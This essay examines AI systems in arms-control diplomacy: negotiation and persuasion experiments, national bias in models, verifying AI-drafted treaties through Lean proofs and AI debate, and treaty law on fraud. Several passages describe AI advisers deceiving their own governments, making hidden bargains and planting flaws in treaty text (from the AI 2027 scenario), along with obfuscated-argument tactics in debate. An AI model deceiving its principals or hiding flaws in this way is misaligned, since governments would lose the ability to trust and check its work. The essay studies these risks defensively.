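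Language models also have trouble using knowledge of the other side strategically. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side valued. The agents modelled those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual moves looked more strategic but the agreements were no more efficient, so an official who reviewed such a transcript could easily overrate the agent.

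Older kinds of software may bargain better than language models over numerical issues. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) set nine language models against three other types of negotiating program in a market with scarce goods. Against the two strongest programs, the language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The models it singles out, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the current best, so the gap may have narrowed. An optimising program could search for a pair of missile caps that suits both sides, but it could not write a definition of "deployed". Developers can combine the two approaches, as in Cicero, a 2022 system that joined a language model to planning software and reached human-level play in the board game Diplomacy (cited in Choi, Choi and Jang, *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, 2026).

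### Bias about countries

An AI system that advises a state also brings assumptions about particular countries from its training data. Early tests mainly measured aggression. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models played nations in simulated crises and, apart from GPT-4, did little to de-escalate even when the scenario was neutral. One untested explanation is that the models learned from international relations scholarship, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate.

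The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found large differences between models on invented diplomatic and military scenarios. According to KIOS, GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation up to 45 per cent of the time. Models also tended to recommend tougher action to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China.

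Choi and colleagues used 722 records from the UN Security Council as a standard for measuring such leanings. In one of their five tests, a model voted as the representative of a permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and the researchers compared its votes with the real ones. In another, they falsely told the model that one permanent member had vetoed a resolution that passed, and asked which member it was. Across the tests, four models placed Russia and China closer to opposition than the researchers' baselines did, and Britain, France and the United States closer to support.

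The voting test is the more convincing of these two because it has a right answer. A well-informed person who had to guess who vetoed a resolution might also name Russia, without prejudice, because it has used the veto often. Errors in predicting votes would matter most in a mediator like the Habermas Machine, which selects proposals by predicting how each party will rank them. If it wrongly predicted that China would object to certain terms, it could discard a workable compromise before anyone saw it. All four models in the study are small or dated, so a ministry would need to repeat the tests on any model it planned to use.

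### Persuasion

An AI adviser could also change what a party wants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 8.2 points further than members of the public. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people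 to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead disappeared, at least over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

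This does not show that an AI adviser could talk a foreign minister into a bad treaty. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, and they talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes. Diplomats know their subject, work in teams and report to governments that may overrule them. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that experienced negotiators might persuade better than the human persuaders they tested. Still, knowing more about the issue gave participants only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. A delegation would also consult its adviser every day for months, and the experiments did not test whether the effect lasts over repeated conversations.

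The finding about volume applies more directly to diplomats. A delegation that gets a long, fast and fact-filled briefing the night before a vote may be no better than the participants at spotting false claims. A ministry could insist on short answers and time to check them, or have a second AI adviser argue against the first. It would also need to consider who supplies the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access.

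### What foreign ministries use

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks made the case for such tools before the current language models appeared. Her *High-Tech International Law* (2020) argued that governments had ignored software that was already proving useful in domestic law and negotiation, and that they should use it to create and implement international law. *Introduction to the Symposium How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect International Law* suggested searching a negotiating partner's statements to the UN General Assembly for patterns and adjusting one's own position accordingly. Her *What Could International Lawyers Do With High-Tech Tools?* (2020) gave a competitive reason as well, urging the United States to consider how China might use the same tools against American aims.

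Most documented use today is research, with some routine drafting. By 2023, IBM's Cognitive Trade Advisor had helped negotiators with questions about trade treaties that might otherwise take weeks to answer, according to Foreign Policy's *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy* (2023). The Technology Modernization Fund, which invests in US government computing, reports that a chat tool it funded for research and drafting has reached 62,000 State Department employees, who estimate that it saves them an average of two hours a week. French diplomats have had DiploIA, a translation and transcription system, since May 2025, according to Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats*. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own assistant to search transcripts and speeches. Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*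 quotes him on its use: "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." The same article describes another use for research, in which the United Nations collected the views of thousands of Libyans in 2020 through a platform called Remesh during the peace process, while people negotiated the settlement.

Other examples are exercises or plans. US diplomats built chatbots for negotiation training during a six-hour event described in The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026). German officials have presented negotiation support tools for the UN climate talks, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow*, but this does not show that delegates relied on them. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* proposes an agent that drafts in diplomatic language and distinguishes,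 for example, between "took note of", which is neutral, and "welcomed", which implies endorsement.

The closest public claim to AI-drafted treaty text came from Russia in November 2026. Presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev told a conference that a user can ask an AI what a diplomatic agreement might look like and then how it could better reflect Russia's position, according to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* notes that he did not say whether he had used AI to prepare negotiations himself. He also said that people must verify the results every time.

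The strongest argument for going further is that AI could help small states do work for which large powers send large teams. Drafting the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics required processing 55,000 public comments and mapping the positions of 193 countries, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, suggests that five people with their own AI systems could possibly match the analysis and drafting of a 50-person mission. This is plausible for research and drafting, where an adequate model may be enough. In bargaining, however, *Project Deal* suggests that the side with the better model gains at the other's expense, and small states are unlikely to own the best one.

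### How far this is from a treaty between rivals

Participants in these experiments exchanged opinions, household goods or imaginary contracts, and none had to fear an attack if the other side cheated. The Habermas Machine searches for wording that people will endorse today. An arms treaty must also hold when one party later sees an advantage in breaking it, so unlike a popular statement, it needs inspections and penalties.

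Secrecy would also make it much harder for an AI mediator to serve a state than a member of the public. The Habermas Machine works from participants' written opinions. A government conceals the lowest terms it would accept, and would hesitate to enter them into a system that its rival, or a foreign company, could read. If the government gave a shared mediator false information, the mediator would predict its preferences wrongly. Tessler and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, and prefer rankings to scores partly because participants can gain from a scoring system by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Rankings reduce the reward for exaggeration, but a state could still misdescribe its position.

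Agreement among negotiators is also only part of the process. In the Habermas Machine experiments, views converged among people who took part in the discussion, but the parliaments that ratify treaties have not taken part. Ratification can stall for decades, as it has for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI mediator could try to predict what each legislature would accept, but the vote may take place years later under a different government.

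Finally, negotiators sometimes want unclear language. Mark Freeman of the Institute for Integrated Transitions, a peacebuilding organisation in Spain, told KIOS that quick framework agreements that leave details for later have advantages over long, comprehensive talks. An AI drafter told to write clearly might define a term such as "explosion" in the test-ban treaty and reopen a dispute that the delegations had agreed to leave alone. It might also write a vague phrase by accident, which both sides would accept because each assumed its own reading. Delegations at least know about a gap they left on purpose, and the negotiating record might explain it. If a model chose the phrase, later interpreters might find no record of what either party meant by it.

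## How a party can check terms it did not write

A government that receives a draft treaty from an AI system needs to check what the words mean, what will follow if every party obeys them, and what the draft leaves out. Lawyers know how to check the meaning, and the Vienna Convention gives them rules for doing so. Consequences and omissions are harder to check, even when every sentence is clear. Consequences depend on how clauses combine and how states react to them, so a reader can't find them in any single clause. A reader can find an omission only by thinking of something the treaty ought to cover. China's leaders in *AI 2027* could have understood every word of the decoy treaty without recognizing its purpose.

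### A missing rule and a crowded treaty

Suppose a draft forbids any party from using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in one AI training run. It defines a run as starting when a developer begins to adjust a model's weights and ending when the developer saves them. A laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, saves it, and starts a new run from the saved weights. After ten such runs, the laboratory has used nine times the cap on the model, but an inspector who measured each run perfectly would report full compliance because each run was under the cap.

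The draft sets a limit per run, so a laboratory could avoid it by splitting one run into ten. A careful reader will probably notice this, as would anyone who has worked with tax or customs rules. The fix is to count all the computing that went into the final weights, including the computing behind any earlier model they came from. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at the same number of operations but applies it to the "cumulative" computation used in training. A reader could more easily miss that the draft ignores the computing used to run finished models, which can generate training material for the next one, because nothing in the text would lead them to ask about it.

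Suppose an agreement has 500 adjustable provisions, such as thresholds, notice periods and exemptions. Any two of them might interact, which gives 500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 pairs. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each pair would need about ten working years. There are also 20,708,500 groups of three, which would take more than 170 working years at one minute each, and over 2.5 billion groups of four.

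Three provisions are enough to hide a serious flaw:

- Inspectors must give 72 hours' notice of a visit.
- A site may close for a week of maintenance if its owner announces this a day ahead.
- A request for inspection lapses if no visit has taken place within five days.

Each of the three rules has an ordinary justification, and any two together are tolerable. With all three in force, a state that receives an inspection request can announce maintenance the same day, keep the site shut until the request expires, and do the same when the inspectors ask again. Inspectors could arrive before the closure began if they didn't have to give notice, or wait until it ended if their request didn't expire.

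Such a flaw could arise by accident, but a drafter could also choose it. If both governments are indifferent about 20 of the 500 provisions, and each of those 20 has two acceptable settings, the drafter can choose among 1,048,576 versions that both would sign, and may pick one that serves a purpose of its own. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) describe the general problem that a misaligned AI system can exploit the choices left open when a task has many acceptable solutions. They propose training AI systems in a competitive game designed so that they gain nothing by exploiting these choices. A cruder defence is for governments to settle the provisions they are indifferent about, by their own choice or by lot, after the AI system has finished drafting.

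### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept a result from an AI system without trusting the system. If the proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can check that each step follows from the steps before it. A reader has to trust Lean and understand the statement of the theorem, but doesn't have to follow the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems and released complete Lean proofs for all of them (Quartz, 2026).

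OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, produced by giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Mathematicians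 therefore have to read and judge most of the collection themselves, and they can't keep up with the volume.

Even a successful check covers less than people tend to assume. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about a simple polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly. They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. That proof shows that the statement is true, but it doesn't verify the argument they submitted.

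They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. At one step the written paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

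Mathematicians can accept that, because a theorem with an unexpected proof is still a theorem. A treaty, however, binds the parties to its written text. If a program proved that a formal version had no loopholes, each government would still have to check that the articles it was about to sign matched that version. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and people can easily translate a well-drafted notice period, but treaties contain far more deliberate vagueness than mathematics does.

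Delegations could avoid translation for some provisions by making the formal version an authentic text. Counting rules, deadlines, formulas and voting thresholds would suit this best. A program could then search every sequence of actions the parties may take, day by day, for one in which an inspection request lapses without a visit. It would find the maintenance loophole almost at once. If the parties closed the loophole, the program could produce a proof that no such sequence remained, and a suspicious government could check the proof on its own computers. The formal part would exclude phrases such as "good faith" and any prediction about what a rival will do once it has fewer missiles.

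Someone must also tell the program what to prove. For the computing cap, the right property is that no model ever receives more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Given that property, a program can easily find the ten-run trick. If the delegations asked only whether each run stays under the cap, they would get a valid proof, but the treaty would still allow the trick. The list of properties can therefore omit the same thing the treaty does. This is still some progress, because the list can be a single page in plain language, which officials can debate even if they could never read 500 provisions together.

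Legibility also matters because officials will have to apply a treaty for decades, often in a hurry, and they can't do that with a text they don't understand, however well it scores on a machine test. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one of the October papers so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

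### Debate between AI advisers

For claims that no program can prove, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's case, and the other defends it, until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. Suppose one adviser claims that the 500-provision agreement gives neither side a way to avoid inspections. The other replies that the provisions on notice, maintenance and lapsed requests together allow it. The judge then has only three provisions to read, because the opposing adviser has already searched the 20 million possible sets of three.

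This works only if the critic can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, splits all the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but no known method finds one in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is false but can't say which interval contains a factor. This obfuscated arguments problem has also appeared in practical debate experiments. A treaty adviser could exploit it by resting its case on thousands of small technical claims, one of them false.

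Their remedy, prover-estimator debate, does not require the critic to locate the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether that estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the last, smallest subclaim. The prover earns points only by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. If one subclaim in ten is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is only slightly off and the prover earns little. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 per cent.

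The price is that some sound arguments lose too. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. In the formal definition, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, and a low ρ means a stable argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives ρ = 4. (The first preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability, which three of the authors later fixed.)

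A claim that no three provisions combine harmfully is about as unstable as an argument can be, because one bad triple overturns it. Its ρ therefore equals the number of triples, 20,708,500. In the protocol from a successor paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic either demonstrates that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim to examine further. A critic who can't locate the flaw can still choose at random, with at least a 1 in ρ chance per round of catching a lie. Over d rounds the debaters therefore need on the order of ρ to the power d attempts. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. In a single round, the critic would need only a handful of attempts for the drug studies but tens of millions for the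 triples.

The new protocol also gives a guarantee for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate gives one only on average over many. This would matter to a government deciding on a single treaty. Under either protocol, though, a party would have to reject the 500-provision agreement if its safety depended on every combination being harmless, even if they all were harmless. I would not count that as a defect of debate, since a treaty like that is fragile whoever drafts it. The parties could write a sturdier one, for example by including four monitoring methods, any one of which would expose a violation. The claim that violations come to light would then fail only if all four methods failed, and ρ would fall to 1.

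These are theorems about ideal debaters, and experiments with real judges give more modest results. The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics that few members of the public know well. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three turns of up to 100 words each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. In a comparison condition called consultancy, judges questioned a single AI adviser defending one of the two statements.

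| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then voted | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but judges who read a debate still chose the wrong answer out of two more than 40 per cent of the time. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy further, but counting the judges' separate votes did. Among judges who had read a debate and were at least 85 per cent sure, three quarters were right, though only about a quarter of judges were that sure. A ministry that used debate should probably have several officials vote before they talk to each other, and treat low confidence among the majority as a reason to wait.

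The result for a single adviser is more worrying, because most delegations would have only one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with the same pattern, in which human judges made many errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Those advisers were told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Most governments should expect better from their own software, but the experiments are a fair model of a compromised adviser.

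Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model did not work reliably. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy dropped from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Carro and colleagues also summarise earlier studies in which debate helped most when the debaters could read a source hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, judges often did as well by answering directly. In a treaty debate everyone has the same text, and the advisers' advantage is that they can search it faster, which none of these experiments tested.

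Debate also requires an opponent that tries to win, and Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 would both have defended the decoy treaty. Even honest advisers may miss the same flaw if they share a blind spot.

### Protections in the text

Some protections need no AI system, and the simplest is a short treaty. Fifty provisions have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and one lawyer spending a minute on each triple could check them all in about two months. But brevity moves some of the difficulty elsewhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has only eleven articles, and governments have argued for decades about what several of them require. Drafters can also keep the main text short by moving detail into annexes and manuals, as the test-ban treaty does with its operational manuals, so a party should count those provisions too.

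The parties can also require a stated reason for each clause. A reviewer can then ask whether the clause does more than its reason requires. For example, if inspection requests lapse after five days "to prevent a backlog", the reviewer can ask why a thirty-day limit would not prevent one. The stated reason may be false, since a model can write a plausible one for any clause, but it gives critics a specific claim to challenge. If the parties adopt the reasons as part of the treaty, later interpreters must also take them into account, which would partly make up for nobody remembering why a model chose a phrase.

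A trial period lets the parties see directly what the terms do in practice. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their own test sites. Two years later they ratified a treaty, signed in 1974, that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. A similar trial with dummy inspections would expose the maintenance loophole as soon as one side tried to use it. Trials are good at finding accidental flaws but much weaker against a designer who knows when the trial ends and can wait, as Consensus-1 does in the race ending when it cures diseases first.

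An expiry date still helps in that case, because the treaty lapses unless the parties act to renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely after seeing how it worked. But expiry ends good treaties as well as bad ones. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Expiry also can't restore what a party has destroyed or replaced by then. The parties to an AI-written treaty would do best to schedule irreversible steps after the first renewal, even if one side wants quick results.

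### Error and fraud

If these precautions fail, a party that discovers a hidden effect may argue that it never validly consented, which differs from withdrawing from a valid treaty. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, a state may invoke a mistake about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded, if that assumption was an essential basis of its consent. It loses this right if its own conduct contributed to the mistake or if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible mistake.

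Article 48 fits some hidden effects better than others. A government that wrongly believed Consensus-1 had benign goals was mistaken about a fact. But if it understood all 500 provisions and failed to foresee how three of them would combine, it made a bad prediction, and the article probably doesn't help it. The same goes for the computing cap, since the delegates knew what was in the text but didn't think of splitting runs. Stated reasons could help here too. If the treaty records that the parties consent on the assumption that the enforcing system has no other instructions, nobody can later deny that the assumption was essential.

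The exception for notice may defeat many claims. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, Thailand argued before the International Court of Justice that a border map contained an error. Thailand, then called Siam, had agreed with France in 1904 that the border would follow a watershed. It lacked the means to survey the border, so it asked French officers to draw the maps. The Court rejected Thailand's argument, partly because competent Siamese officials had seen the map and not objected. A state that lets a rival's AI system do the technical drafting, and then accepts the result, is in a similar position. Years of public warnings about misaligned AI would make its case harder. It could reply that a general warning is not notice of a particular flaw, especially one that no examination would have found. I think that is the better argument, but no court has had to decide it.

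Article 49 applies when the "fraudulent conduct of another negotiating State" induced a state to conclude the treaty, even if the deceived state was careless. The Convention defines a negotiating state as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, so an AI system cannot be one. Whether an AI system's deception counts under Article 49 depends on the system's connection to a government, and the scenarios include three different cases.

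In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-4 tells the White House about the hidden bargain, and American officials present the treaty to China anyway. This looks like ordinary fraud by a state using software. In the race ending, neither government knows about the bargain, so no official has acted dishonestly. China might argue that a state is responsible for whatever it sends to negotiate, much as it is responsible for an official who exceeds instructions. The United States would reply that fraud requires an intention to deceive, and that it was deceived as well. On the present wording, the United States probably has the stronger position, so China would have to argue error instead of fraud.

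DeepCent-2 lied to its own government, but a state can't plead fraud by its own adviser. Article 50 of the Convention does let a state invoke the corruption of its representative by another negotiating state, and DeepCent-2 delivered China's consent in return for a share of space, which resembles a bribe. But the Convention treats a representative as a person whom a state has authorised to act for it, and DeepCent-2 only advised such people.

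Even a state with a strong claim may achieve little. It must notify the other parties and normally wait three months for objections. If they object and the dispute is not settled, the Convention provides only for conciliation, which produces a non-binding report. A state that learns the facts and carries on as before can lose the right to make the claim. The United States has never ratified the Convention, although it accepts much of the text as customary law.

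The parties could close part of the gap by negotiating a clause that makes each state answerable for false statements by any AI system it uses in the talks, even if its officials didn't know they were false. The clause could also treat an undisclosed bargain between those systems as fraud by every state that used them. Governments might resist such broad liability for software they can't fully inspect. A delegation that hears this objection learns something about how far the other side trusts its own AI adviser.

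## From sensor data to a finding of violation

Once a treaty is in force, someone has to work out from recordings, photographs and documents whether the parties are complying with it. Software already does part of this work. A government depends more heavily on the software when its conclusions go further beyond the data. A program that monitors nuclear tests infers that the ground shook at a certain place and time, and an analyst can check this against the recordings. A program that looked for biological weapons would have to infer a laboratory's purpose, which no recording shows.

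### Listening for nuclear tests

Seismic stations pick up vibrations all day, many of them from wind, ocean waves and traffic. For each station, software compares the average strength of the signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and logs an "arrival" when the ratio passes a threshold. It records the time, the strength, the direction the wave came from and its "slowness", which indicates how steeply the wave rose through the earth and so roughly how far it travelled. Another program then matches arrivals at different stations that came from the same earthquake or explosion. This is difficult because the network logs many thousands of arrivals a day, as many as 90 per cent of them are false, and seismologists know only approximately how long seismic waves take to travel between two points.

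The test-ban organisation's data centre in Vienna long relied on a program called Global Association to identify events from sensor data. According to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), the program missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant size range, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. A large team of analysts corrected its lists by hand.

Their own program, also called NET-VISA, contains a model of how events produce arrivals. One half of the model gives the probability of any set of events before the program has seen any data. It assumes about 4.6 events an hour worldwide, most of them near past earthquakes, and makes each step up in magnitude ten times rarer. The other half gives the probability that the stations would record what they did record if those events had taken place. Bayes' rule combines the two:

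P(events | arrivals) ∝ P(events) × P(arrivals | events)

The program searches for the set of events that makes this product largest. It takes an arrival, uses its direction and slowness to estimate where the wave began, and tries events in that area. It attaches other arrivals that fit, adjusts each event's place, time, depth and magnitude, and deletes any event that explains its arrivals worse than noise would.

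The method also treats missing detections as evidence. Suppose three distant stations record arrivals that fit an explosion in a desert, but a sensitive station near the desert records nothing. The older program would ignore the nearby station, while NET-VISA would lower the event's score because that station should also have detected a real explosion of that size.

Arora and his co-authors trained NET-VISA on two and a half months of data and tested it on seven other days, treating the analysts' final list of 832 events as correct. The older program found 69.7 per cent of these events and NET-VISA found 88.5 per cent, reducing missed events from about 252 to about 96 without adding false ones. The comparison slightly favoured NET-VISA because it could build events from a group of auxiliary stations that the older program used only as supporting evidence. In a later evaluation at the data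 centre, Arora (2013) reported two to three times fewer missed events at the same rate of false ones.

The analysts' list, which served as the answer key, was itself incomplete. A much denser local network gives a better record of events in the continental United States. Of the events between magnitude 3 and 4.5 in that record, NET-VISA found roughly half and the analysts' list included 7 per cent.

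The model expects events near past earthquakes, but a state might test a bomb where earthquakes are rare. The developers therefore spread one thousandth of the location probability evenly over the globe, so that the program rules out no place entirely. An unusual location still lowers an event's score, though this hardly matters for a well-recorded explosion. North Korea's test of February 2013 lost about 13 points on a logarithmic scale, against a total score of more than 800. The reduction matters more for faint signals, and a state that wanted to hide a test would aim for a faint signal. One small earthquake north-east of New Zealand in the test week scored only 16, and it would have lost about seven of those points if the same signals had led to a place where earthquakes are rare.

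Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed NET-VISA's output as a supplement to the older program's list. They correct that list first, then review the extra events NET-VISA proposes. In 2025 the signatory states' technical committee agreed to make NET-VISA's list the starting point instead. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records this approval but does not report that the centre has made the switch.

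Analysts review the software's list of events, correcting arrival times, separating events it has merged and removing false ones. In the first year after the centre extended NET-VISA to all types of station, about half of the program's events had no match in the analysts' published bulletin, although some of these were real but too faint to qualify. Analysts are less able to find events the software missed, because they start from its list and do not systematically search the rest of the data. Better software reduces the risk of missed events but also makes the analysts more dependent on one program.

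Other governments can check the result themselves. The organisation sends signatory states the raw recordings along with its bulletins, transmitting about 36 gigabytes of data and products a day. It also distributes free analysis software, and since 2022 it has helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres. A government that suspects NET-VISA missed something can have its own seismologists reanalyse the same recordings with its own program, though it still has to trust the stations that made them.

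### Two faint signals from 2020

An event on NET-VISA's list has a time, a place and a magnitude, but no cause. States can disagree about the cause, as a recent dispute shows. In February 2026 the United States accused China of testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw put the test at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

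The test-ban organisation issued two statements. The first, CTBTO (2026), said that the monitoring system can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. According to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), the statement added that the system had detected nothing on that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that further analysis had not changed this. Eleven days later, after Yeaw had named a time, a second statement from the CTBTO (2026) said that the system had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, and gave coordinates for them roughly 60 kilometres from each other. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first could easily have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing.

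Both governments claimed more than the organisation did. Yeaw said that neither mining nor an earthquake fitted the signal, which was "what you would expect with a nuclear explosive test", and that he had additional data, as National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the organisation's first statement as a refutation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that nobody could determine the cause with confidence "with this data alone" (Newswav's *United States alleges 2020 Chinese nuclear test as Beijing rejects ‘unfounded’ claim*). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way in satellite photographs, and no seismic event at the test site in several public geological databases.

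Better software could narrow the disagreement somewhat. A research successor to NET-VISA works directly from the recorded waveforms, so it doesn't discard everything below the arrival threshold. In tests described in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), it found many additional small events and cut the average location error by a factor of four. More precise locations for the two events of 2020 would be useful, since a signal from under the Chinese test site is harder to explain away than one from open desert. But lowering the detection limit by one unit of magnitude brings in about ten times as many earthquakes, along with mine blasts, so users will have more unexplained signals unless they can also identify the causes.

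The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve ambiguous signals. In Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, Floyd says that final confirmation "must still come from what is found on the ground". The organisation planned to rehearse such an inspection in Namibia in October and November 2026. Until the treaty enters into force, however, governments in a case like that of June 2020 have only the recordings and their own suspicions.

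### Counting missiles from above

When New START expired, the United States and Russia lost their agreed inspections of each other's nuclear forces. The two countries had already suspended inspection visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the visits never resumed. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes a substitute called "cooperative technical means". The name adapts "national technical means", the term arms control treaties have long used for each side's spy satellites, and the difference is that the state under observation helps. A video news report on Dailymotion describes the idea as replacing inspectors with "satellites – and algorithms".

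The first START treaty, signed in 1991, is a precedent for this kind of cooperation. Several times a year, each side could ask the other to bring mobile missile launchers into the open so that satellites could count them. A new agreement could apply the same method to silos. Suppose a state declares that 100 of its silos are empty, but it has secretly put missiles in ten of them. Each year, its rival chooses ten silos at random and asks for their lids to be open when a satellite passes over. The chance that every choice misses the hidden missiles is about 33 per cent in the first year and 11 per cent over two years. These odds don't depend on AI, because the silos are chosen at random and an official can see a missile in the photograph.

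AI would be more useful for searching. Satellites produce far more images than people can study, and a program that compares this week's images with last week's can direct analysts to new roads, fences or holes in the ground. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how human researchers outside government found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. A program could do the first pass of such a search over a whole country every few days. False alarms would do little harm, because an analyst could reject a wrongly flagged grain store in a minute.

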